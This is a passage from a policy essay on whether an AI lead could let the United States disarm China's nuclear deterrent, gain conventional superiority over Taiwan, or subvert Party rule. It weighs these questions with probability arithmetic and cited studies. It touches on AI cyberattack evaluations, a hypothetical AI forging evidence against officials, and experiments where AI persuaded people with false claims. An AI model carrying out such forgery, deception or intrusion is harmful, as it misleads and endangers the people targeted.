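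The obvious defence is to keep nuclear systems physically disconnected from outside networks (air-gapped) and to use printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. An air gap is no guarantee, since the Stuxnet virus crossed one to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges. But Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that nuclear weapons are old, rather simple machines that can work with 1950s technology, and that nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network.

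A defender can often quickly fix a weakness it knows about, so the danger is one it has not noticed. If the attacker probes the system, it may reveal the flaw and prompt the defender to repair it, but without probing it cannot be sure that the flaw is still there.

Some of the fixes would preserve the threat of retaliation but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed its leaders, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop it.

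### Missile defence

No country has a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its whole territory, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Russia's system covers only Moscow, and China has no nationwide system. If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor's chance of success were independent, each warhead would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. The 44 interceptors would be enough for only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, while one surviving submarine could launch dozens.

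Aschenbrenner supports the case for better defences by citing Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when the defenders claimed to have shot down 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. That rate was a success against conventional weapons, but against 300 nuclear warheads it would still mean three nuclear explosions.

Pimpale proposes making interceptors cheap enough that a country could afford vast numbers of them. About 100,000 would be in orbit, at a cost of roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each, to hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. The plan needs so many because only a few would be near the launch site at any moment, and a submarine that fired ten or more missiles in quick succession could use those up. AI would also help cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million.

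The main obstacle to missile defence has always been the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. The defender would have the advantage if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same.

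Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on the figures Pimpale gives for two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research, development and overheads account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, and production accounts for the rest. If AI eliminated research, development and overhead costs entirely, a third to a half of the spending would remain, so production and parts would have to become far cheaper too. Pimpale thinks they might, since a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

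Fearon argues that a rival could get round even an excellent shield by using missiles that change course unpredictably, adding decoys, sending underwater drones into harbours or smuggling bombs into the country. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, though Pimpale notes that nobody has confirmed that it works. A desperate government might even threaten to damage the climate by setting off a huge stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory. Goldstein and Salib think such a threat would make missile defence irrelevant. However, the threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal.

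Pimpale accepts that no likely shield could stop an intact arsenal. The shield is meant to stop the few dozen warheads that might survive a first strike, and it would take three to five years to build. Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, so the rival would have most of that time to respond.

### Two survivors out of 200

To see how good a disarming strike would have to be, suppose a country has 200 warheads it could deliver, and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. If the probability of destroying each warhead is 0.999, that chance rises to about 82 per cent.

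| Deliverable warheads | Chance that none survives if each is destroyed with probability 0.99 | With probability 0.999 | With probability 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

An attacker that wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 200 warheads would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one. Few complicated machines work that reliably, even without an enemy trying to make them fail.

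Missile defence would make the task easier. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the 200 warheads and shoots down 90 per cent of the rest, each warhead has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, and the chance that none gets through is again about 82 per cent. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the whole scheme viable, since stopping most of a handful of warheads is much easier than stopping most of 200.

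The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently, which is unrealistic because many warheads share a submarine. Suppose the 200 are on ten submarines with 20 each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still two, but the chance that none survives is now about 90 per cent. If the attacker misses a submarine, though, at least 20 warheads survive.

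A single mistake could also affect the whole operation. If the plan leaked, for example, the victim might send its submarines to sea and its launchers onto the roads. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that this happens and half the warheads survive, and that the attack otherwise works perfectly. The average number of survivors is again two, but the attacker now has a 98 per cent chance of complete success and a 2 per cent chance of facing 100 warheads. So for any given average, linked failures make complete success more likely and the remaining failures far worse.

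They also limit how confident the attacker can be. Suppose the 0.999 in the table depends on a new sensor system, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the system does not work as its designers believe. If it doesn't, some warheads will almost certainly survive. The attacker's chance of destroying all 200 is then about 74 per cent instead of 82, and better missiles could never raise it above 90. The attacker has to estimate how likely its assumptions are to be wrong, and it has very little evidence for that estimate.

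### Could an attacker be sure?

Fearon's objection to a disarming strike is mainly about this lack of evidence. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work correctly at almost the same time. A government can test many of the parts, but it has no realistic way to test the whole operation against an enemy. It could run simulations, which AI might improve, but they would rest on many assumptions, and nobody could tell whether AI had made the forecasts more accurate.

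Edward Geist (*Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, 2023) goes further. According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in computer science imply no computer could combine the sensor data well enough to make such a strike possible, and that the defender can always make the problem harder by adding decoys. Geist and Alvin Moon have also described limits that physics and computational complexity would impose even on a superintelligence. Fearon doesn't endorse Geist's stronger claim, and it probably proves less than it seems to. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and an attacker with a strong missile defence might need only an approximate answer.

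In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. It seems unlikely that any president would risk losing several cities by acting on that claim. But presidents might come to trust an AI that had been right about everything they could check, and some leaders accept more risk than others.

Fearon also objects that if people can credit a superintelligence with any ability that physics allows, then it can defeat every countermeasure and there is nothing left to discuss. His example is an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons. He says a country facing such an AI might have several worse problems than the loss of its deterrent. His objection is reasonable when applied to Aschenbrenner's suggestion that an AI might switch off all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely,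 but it is weaker against Pimpale, who relies mostly on technologies that engineers already understand.

Fearon and Pimpale disagree largely about speed. Both expect the defender to respond. Fearon thinks the defender has plenty of good options, even without advanced AI of its own, but Pimpale thinks the attacker could counter each one faster than the defender could invent the next. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are closer to Fearon, though Lalwani accepts that a very fast jump in AI could change the answer.

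Pimpale's own timetable suggests that the present American lead of seven to nine months would not be enough. After gaining a sufficient lead, the leading country would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. If the American lead did not grow, China would have equally good AI long before the Americans had finished building, and could use it to protect its own forces. The lead would first have to grow to several years, which Pimpale thinks could happen if AI began to speed up its own development and the leading laboratories got better at keeping secrets.

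Surprise also conflicts with coercion. A country that prepares in secret gives its rival no reason to adapt, but it gains nothing until it attacks, and it could lose its whole advantage if a spy finds out. A country that displays its new weapons might get its way without a war, but its rival could then start building countermeasures. Since a threat can work if the rival merely believes it, a government might claim that it could disarm its rival even if it had no intention of trying.

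### Why Beijing has more to fear

China's nuclear arsenal is growing fast but is still much smaller than America's. The Pentagon's estimate, as Pimpale reports it, rose from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects about 1,000 by 2030. The American government put its own stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Neither country could launch its whole stockpile at once, and some of China's weapons cannot reach the United States.

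A smaller force gives an attacker fewer weapons to find and leaves fewer surviving missiles for a missile shield to stop. If an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, its chance of destroying them all falls by more than half when the force grows from 200 warheads to 1,000. China's nuclear expansion is therefore already a defence against this kind of attack, whatever its leaders think of AI.

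Geography also affects how hard each country's submarines are to find. China keeps its missile submarines close to home, so the United States would know roughly where to look, although it would have to search in waters the Chinese navy monitors. A Chinese attacker would have to search most of the Atlantic and Pacific. But the United States, unlike China, has no mobile launchers on land, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would leave it dependent on silos and bombers for retaliation, and those might not survive a surprise attack.

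Chinese leaders also have recent experience of a weak deterrent. Some scholars believe that China could not reliably have retaliated against the United States until about 2010. Since then it has built early-warning radars and probably early-warning satellites, and a Chinese military text allows for launching missiles before enemy warheads land. When the United States put the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea to protect it from North Korea, Beijing objected that the system might help the Americans tell Chinese warheads from decoys. China was worried about a small improvement in American defences, well short of anything that could disarm it.

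The fear could do harm even if nobody built the weapons. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in an essay for Perry World House and RAND that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more warheads and to give themselves less time to decide whether a warning is real. Fearon thinks a planned disarming attack is unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side is tempted to strike first because it fears the other is about to.

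This evidence suggests that q in the earlier inequality, the chance that a rival's lead would be decisive, is low as long as the lead is only a few months. Beijing might still greatly overestimate q. But a government that fears for its deterrent can add launchers, decoys and submarines, which carries less risk of war than attacking the rival's AI.

Attacking the AI project makes sense only if the government thinks these measures will fail or come too late. Pimpale points out that such an attack has to happen early, because destroying data centres achieves little once the rival has built the weapons. At that early stage, the government would be risking war to prevent a disarming strike, with almost no evidence that such a strike was possible.

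## From an AI lead to conventional military superiority

A country that could not disarm its rival might still use an AI lead to win a conventional war. If it could reliably sink the rival's ships and shoot down its aircraft, it could get its way in disputes that neither side would start a nuclear war over. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects nuclear weapons to protect a great power's core interests even against a rival with AGI, but points out that great powers also have many other interests.

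To win such a war, the leading country has to turn a capable model into weapons and train units to use them. CNAS warns that this process could sometimes fail altogether. Andrew Lohn similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that better AI may give an army little advantage at a task limited by something other than thinking. Even a large advantage may not win the war if the enemy finds a way round it. Lohn also suspects that one side's lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting" to be decisive very often.

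### From a model to a fielded force

Suppose a country wants to use its AI to build a new long-range attack drone. The AI could speed up every step, but some steps much more than others.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, simulations, software | Decisions about what to build, data on the enemy's weapons |
| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Flying real prototypes |
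| Production | Factory layout, scheduling, quality control | Machine tools, motors, explosives, skilled workers, budgets |
| Training and doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) | Simulators, war games | Practice, and officers willing to change their habits |
| Integration with other forces | Code that links the drone to radios and sensors | Old equipment, secrecy rules, jammed communications |

As an invented example, suppose the drone needs 20 months of design, 10 of testing, 15 to set up production and 15 for training and integration, or five years in all. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the programme still takes 42 months. To get it under two years, AI would also have to roughly halve the time for everything else.

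Large weapons take much longer to develop and field than small drones. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Small drones in Ukraine can go from an idea to the front in months, and engineers can change their software in days. A short AI lead therefore matters most for cheap weapons and software, which are also what a rival can copy or counter fastest.

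The later steps depend heavily on people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), for the OpenAI study *AI and International Security*, that assimilation matters more than the technology. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the Pentagon wants its forces to integrate new commercial models within 30 days of release, but a model that runs well in a Virginia data centre is useless on a ship without the hardware for it. He adds that the US Army trains some officers as AI specialists but promotes them less often than their peers, because the four-year programme makes them miss assignments they need for promotion.

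The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the Royal Navy mostly used them to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use them as their main striking force. The United States and China can both afford military AI, so on Horowitz's theory they would find it harder to reorganise their forces around it than to pay for it.

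Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding credits America's rise to its many ordinary engineers, who spread new machinery through its factories. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

Other writers think China is the faster adopter. Dotterrer cites the analyst Shannon Vaughn, who thinks Beijing has built its institutions to move commercial technology into the armed forces quickly. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) cites a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what the military wants, but not what its units can use. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how well its forces would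 adapt. On the American side, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, complains that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that speed would win but then did not get the budget to match.

### Could AI remove the delays?

Some people would object that all this assumes human researchers and factory workers. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have advanced by about a century, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. They do not predict this, and they report that very few studies have measured AI's effect on science so far and that experts disagree widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan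 warn that AI might slow science down if it helps researchers get good predictions out of bad theories.

In this scenario, someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Automated research shortens the step in the first row of the table and helps with the second. To shorten the third, a country would need robots that could do most factory work, including building more robots. A robot workforce that doubled every year would take ten years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubled every three months would take two and a half. With growth that fast, the country that started first could soon have a very large advantage in weapons.

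Robots are not close to this yet. According to Caixin Global, Stanford's AI Index puts their success rate at real-world tasks at about 12 per cent. Even if the United States leads in AI research, China may be better placed to build the robots. According to The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) notes that China is investing in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, partly because some researchers see this as another route to general intelligence.

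### How far ahead is the leader?

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's seven-month average comes from comparing the two countries' best models since 2023 on an index that combines many tests. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but this is not a comparison between countries, and it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models.

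Even the conversion from points to months is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would equal about seven months rather than four. The methods can disagree because scores rise in jumps. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score just under 152, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at only two or three months. None of these figures includes unreleased models or measures military usefulness.

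A gap of seven months looks trivial beside a weapon that takes ten years to field, but the comparison can mislead. If both countries take equally long to turn AI into weapons, the follower's weapons also arrive seven months late, however long the process is. In general,

lead in fielded weapons = lead in AI + (follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time)

If the United States is seven months ahead in AI but takes 36 months to field a weapon that China can field in 24, China gets the weapon five months earlier. A difference in fielding times can easily be larger than the gap in AI.

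A few months' delay also matters less when forces are large and their weapons last for decades. If each side replaces a tenth of its weapons every year, a seven-month lead means that at any moment about 6 per cent of the leader's weapons are of a kind the follower does not have yet.

Automated AI research could make the same seven-month lead matter much more. Suppose both countries improve their AI at the same speed until it reaches a level at which it triples the speed of further research. The leader gets there seven months before the follower, and in those seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old rate. On Epoch's index, that would widen the gap from about 8 points to about 25. If the follower then speeds up in the same way, it will stay seven months behind, but it will face a much more capable rival throughout.

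The time gap would grow if the leader could run more experiments, and the leading American laboratories have far more computing power than the Chinese ones. But Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The follower could also copy the leader. Dotterrer thinks the main ideas in AI spread within weeks or months, because researchers publish them and companies release their models. If the laboratories become more secretive, ideas will spread more slowly and spies will matter more. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

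### Advantages that need no factory

An AI lead could help almost at once in areas that need only new software, such as planning. Pruet and colleagues describe operations that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. If one side's AI can look eight decisions ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that the second cannot detect. A small increase in how far an AI can look ahead could therefore have a sudden effect, once it exceeds the depth of a typical trap.

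Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence would help that much in war, because a sensible enemy makes itself unpredictable. Even a perfect intelligence would win only a third of its rock-paper-scissors games against someone who chooses at random. Germany defeated France in 1940 through a clever deception, but if the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. The analogy with rock-paper-scissors is imperfect, though, because in war a side that can work out which options are worth randomising between has a real advantage.

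The other is cyberattack, where Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute study this by putting a model in a simulated computer network and counting how many steps of an attack it completes without help. In a typical exercise, the model has to get in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach protected data. Pruet and colleagues cite cybersecurity as an example of a narrow field in which AI is improving especially fast.

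A high score on a simulated network shows that a model can chain many steps together, which used to need a skilled team. It is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a defended military network. A simulated network has to contain a way in, and it often lacks defenders who notice the intrusion and shut it down. In a real operation, unlike in a test, a failed attempt can warn the enemy and end access that took years to gain. Military networks also contain unusual equipment that the attacker cannot practise on, and their most important parts may not connect to the internet.

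To help win a battle, an attacker who gets into a system must also disable something important at the right time and keep it disabled for long enough. Weisiger notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable the country. An attacker with a much better AI might do more, but the defender can use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, and that AI may be only a few months behind.

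### Would a lead decide a war over Taiwan?

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty obliging it to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons and might fight for it. To invade, China would have to move a large army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while Taiwan and perhaps the United States tried to sink its ships.

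Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, which should help Taiwan. But China could try a blockade instead of an invasion, and Taiwan imports almost all its energy. A force that fights with drones also needs a constant supply of new ones, and American replacements would have to cross the Pacific, while Chinese factories are close by. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which means telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how. China probably has the advantage in numbers near its own coast, but deception and mission command would help defenders who are scattered and cut off.

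A temporary lead would probably be worth more to China than to the United States, because China would choose when to attack. China could invade during an 18-month lead in weapons, whereas an American lead of the same length could deter an invasion only while it lasted, and China could wait for it to end. China's advantage is limited, however, because it would have to recognise that it was ahead and prepare a huge landing without giving the United States time to react.

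However, the United States is in the lead, and Beijing might not expect that lead to be temporary. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon make an invasion of Taiwan permanently impossible, they might attack the island before the new weapons arrived. This is the same commitment problem as in Powell's model, but the target would be Taiwan rather than a data centre. Chinese leaders could also attack American AI projects to keep the option of force open.

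A defeat over Taiwan would matter to either country even if its homeland were never in danger. Japan and the Philippines might doubt American protection if China took the island, and the Chinese navy would find it easier to operate in the open Pacific. The United States would lose much of its position in Asia, and the world might lose the factories that make most of its advanced chips. If China tried and failed, it would keep its current territory and its nuclear weapons, but its leaders might be in trouble at home after promising unification for so long.

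For the United States, the main thing at stake is primacy. On the invented scale used earlier, a threat to primacy could justify sabotaging a Chinese AI project but not bombing it. What is at stake for Beijing depends on whether its leaders see Taiwan as a question of rank or of their own survival.

Either government could also respond to its rival's AI-enabled weapons instead of the AI itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Around Taiwan, much of this would consist of mines, decoys, missiles and stockpiles, which a country can start buying before it knows who will be ahead in AI.

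## Could a US AI lead undermine Communist Party rule in China?

Mines, decoys and missiles are useful against a foreign army, but they would not protect the Chinese Communist Party from Chinese citizens or its own officials. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991 despite the country's nuclear weapons. If American AI could help cause a similar collapse in China, Beijing might see a large American lead as a threat to the regime even if it never expected a war.

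For subversion to work, five things would have to be true:

1. The United States would want to bring the Party down.
2. AI would let it reach Chinese citizens or members of the elite.
3. What it told them would change their beliefs.
4. Changed beliefs would turn into organised opposition, or into defections by people with power.
5. The Party would be unable to stop this.

If each of these five steps had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. If each had an 80 per cent chance, it would be about 33 per cent. On the invented scale used earlier, where losing power is as bad as a major war, a 3 per cent chance is too low to justify even covert sabotage of American AI, while a 33 per cent chance is enough to justify a missile strike. Ordinary differences of opinion about each step can therefore lead to opposite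 conclusions.

American success might discredit the Party even if no one in Washington intended it. A United States with overwhelming military superiority might also order China's leaders to step down without persuading anyone.

### What Americans say they want

Aschenbrenner proposes in Situational Awareness that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal that includes "noninterference in their affairs". Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years over the Party, but adds that "we do not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people". Party officials would probably notice that this assurance does not extend to the Party.

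Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He also wants them to "win the information war" with superior AI and to open information channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block. The title of the Journal of Political Risk's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* shows that one commentator had already read an earlier essay of his as a plan to change China's political system.

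The views of American presidents matter more than Amodei's, because presidents command the country's spies. Reason (2026), an American magazine, describes how the overthrow of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, left Washington's foreign policy elite eager for more overthrows. They saw an opportunity in Iran's uprising of January 2026, and the Trump administration has since considered attacking Cuba. None of these countries has nuclear weapons or an economy close to the size of China's. American presidents have been more careful with large nuclear powers. In August 1991 George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because he feared disorder in a country full of nuclear weapons.

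A future US president might well want a weaker Communist Party without wanting it to collapse, but Chinese leaders can't know who that president will be.

### Getting past the firewall

China blocks many foreign websites through a system called the Great Firewall. The cheapest way around it is a virtual private network, or VPN, which hides which sites a user visits. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when people get free access to blocked websites.

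Researchers randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep using the censored internet or to receive 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the firewall. Nearly half of the students given the tools never used them. Among those who did, almost none spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign websites, then quizzes on the news with small cash rewards. These students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

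Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news to them. If fear of punishment had kept them from reading it, a few quizzes would probably not have changed their minds. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had treated censorship as a matter of supply and neglected demand, and that "we need to tell people where to look."

A chatbot could do that. Someone who opened it for help with an essay or a rash might later ask about the news, and the chatbot could suggest things to read and answer follow-up questions. Nobody seems to have tested this in China.

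The Party's obvious response is to block the chatbot, but blocking can backfire. Chen and Yang cite a study by William Hobbs and Molly Roberts of the Chinese government's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got VPNs to keep using it, and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. A foreign AI that the Party allowed in and later banned could therefore do more damage than one it never allowed in.

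So far the problem has hardly arisen, partly because of American choices. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Anthropic also wants Washington to help stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by collecting huge numbers of their answers, a practice known as distillation. Keeping models away from China to protect the American lead is hard to reconcile with using them to win over the Chinese public.

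A government could still try channels that do not depend on the Chinese network, such as satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones. The Party could jam the signal, punish people who used it or make manufacturers disable the feature, but it would probably miss some users.

### How far AI can change minds

The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

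| Who did the persuading | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win up to £1,000. Yet none of them individually did better than the AI's average.

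The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 for the restricted one. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and readers mostly couldn't tell them apart.

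In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the fundraisers about 7 pence. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action costs them less than £1 and carries no risk of arrest.

These effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

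Limited reach would reduce a campaign's effect on average opinion. Chen and Yang cite a 2010 estimate that 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought tools for evading censorship. If each of them had one conversation as effective as those in the British experiments, average opinion among all users would move by about 0.4 points, falling to less than 0.1 after some months. Repeated conversations with the same people could have a larger effect, but nobody has measured how much they add up.

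An average can also hide a large minority. Three per cent of China's more than a billion internet users is over 30 million people, and a revolution can succeed without majority support.

Personalisation might make such a campaign stronger, for example by appealing to one person's patriotism and another's worries about house prices, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, in which personalisation had only small effects. Personalisation would also require data about Chinese citizens that the Party has and Washington mostly does not.

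The political conversations in the British experiments were about policies in a democracy, and the participants had agreed to take part. A Chinese citizen might stop listening after learning that the chatbot belonged to a foreign government. But the conversations might also be more effective in China, because many of the facts would be new to people there.

### From private doubt to open opposition

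Chen and Yang's students who read the foreign news reported 21 per cent less trust in the Chinese government and were more pessimistic about the economy, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. They were, however, 64 per cent more likely to intend to go to graduate school abroad. A government whose critics emigrate loses some talent, but it may also be more secure.

The news did not spread far either. If a student read about a censored event, their roommate became only about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In the researchers' simulations, giving many more students free access would not have spread the information widely among students. Giving all of them encouragement as well would have, and that could have put the censors under serious pressure, though well-informed students would not necessarily have formed an opposition movement.

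People who dislike a government usually hide their dislike, so nobody knows how many others feel the same way. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Once a few people protest safely, others realise they are not alone, and a regime that looked solid can fall in weeks. An AI campaign might therefore achieve more by showing people how many of their neighbours agree with them than by changing anyone's opinion. Neither the campaign's organisers nor the Party could predict when this would work.

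Protesters would still need some way to organise, and the Party heavily restricts religious groups, unions and other associations, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*. The Party can also change an unpopular policy without losing power. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, police tracked down many of the protesters, and no lasting movement emerged.

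Elites may be more vulnerable than the public, because a few dozen people who command troops or police matter more than millions of ordinary citizens. An AI could search stolen emails and company records for hidden fortunes, then send each senior official evidence of what his colleagues were saying about him. It could also forge some of the evidence, but a few convincing forgeries would make it easier for officials to dismiss the real documents.

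Exposing corruption can divide an elite, but it can also give the leader an excuse to purge it. China's leaders faced similar exposure without AI in 2012, when Bloomberg and *The New York Times* reported on the wealth of relatives of Xi Jinping and of the premier, Wen Jiabao. Beijing blocked both websites, and neither man lost his job over the reports. Xi then ran an anti-corruption campaign that removed many of his rivals.

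### Succeeding where the Party fails

The United States might discredit the Party just by outperforming China. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) notes that the Soviet Sputnik satellite and the American moon landing brought no direct military or economic benefit, yet each advertised its country's political system. If American AI cured several cancers and doubled incomes while Chinese growth stalled, it would be a far bigger advertisement.

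However, the Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 22 years after the moon landing. Seeing another country's success every night does not always make people discontented with their own government. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with the communist regime than those who could not. They watched it mostly for entertainment, which seems to have made life under communism easier to bear.

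The comparison may have mattered more to Soviet leaders than to the public. Mikhail Gorbachev and his advisers knew how far their economy had fallen behind, which was one reason for the reforms that eventually destroyed the system. Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely and are unlikely to repeat it by accident. They could also buy or copy the cures, and point to American unemployment if AI took Americans' jobs.

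Discrediting the Party in this way would also be slow, and the Party would have years to catch up or change its policies.

### The record of covert regime change

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, reports that 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39 per cent) replaced the leader. The United States was most likely to succeed against weak democracies that were already its allies, whereas China is a powerful authoritarian rival.

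Some methods worked much better than others. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, say that supporting dissidents toppled the government in only about 10 per cent of cases. Attempts to assassinate leaders such as Fidel Castro failed repeatedly, while coups had a better record. AI persuasion would mostly be a way of supporting dissidents, so on this record the 39 per cent figure is far too high.

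O'Rourke also argues that the United States attempts regime change only if it has a lasting conflict of interests with the target and sees a plausible alternative government. China has none, because the Party does not let one develop. In the early Cold War, the CIA supported resistance groups in communist Albania and Soviet Ukraine, and both efforts failed.

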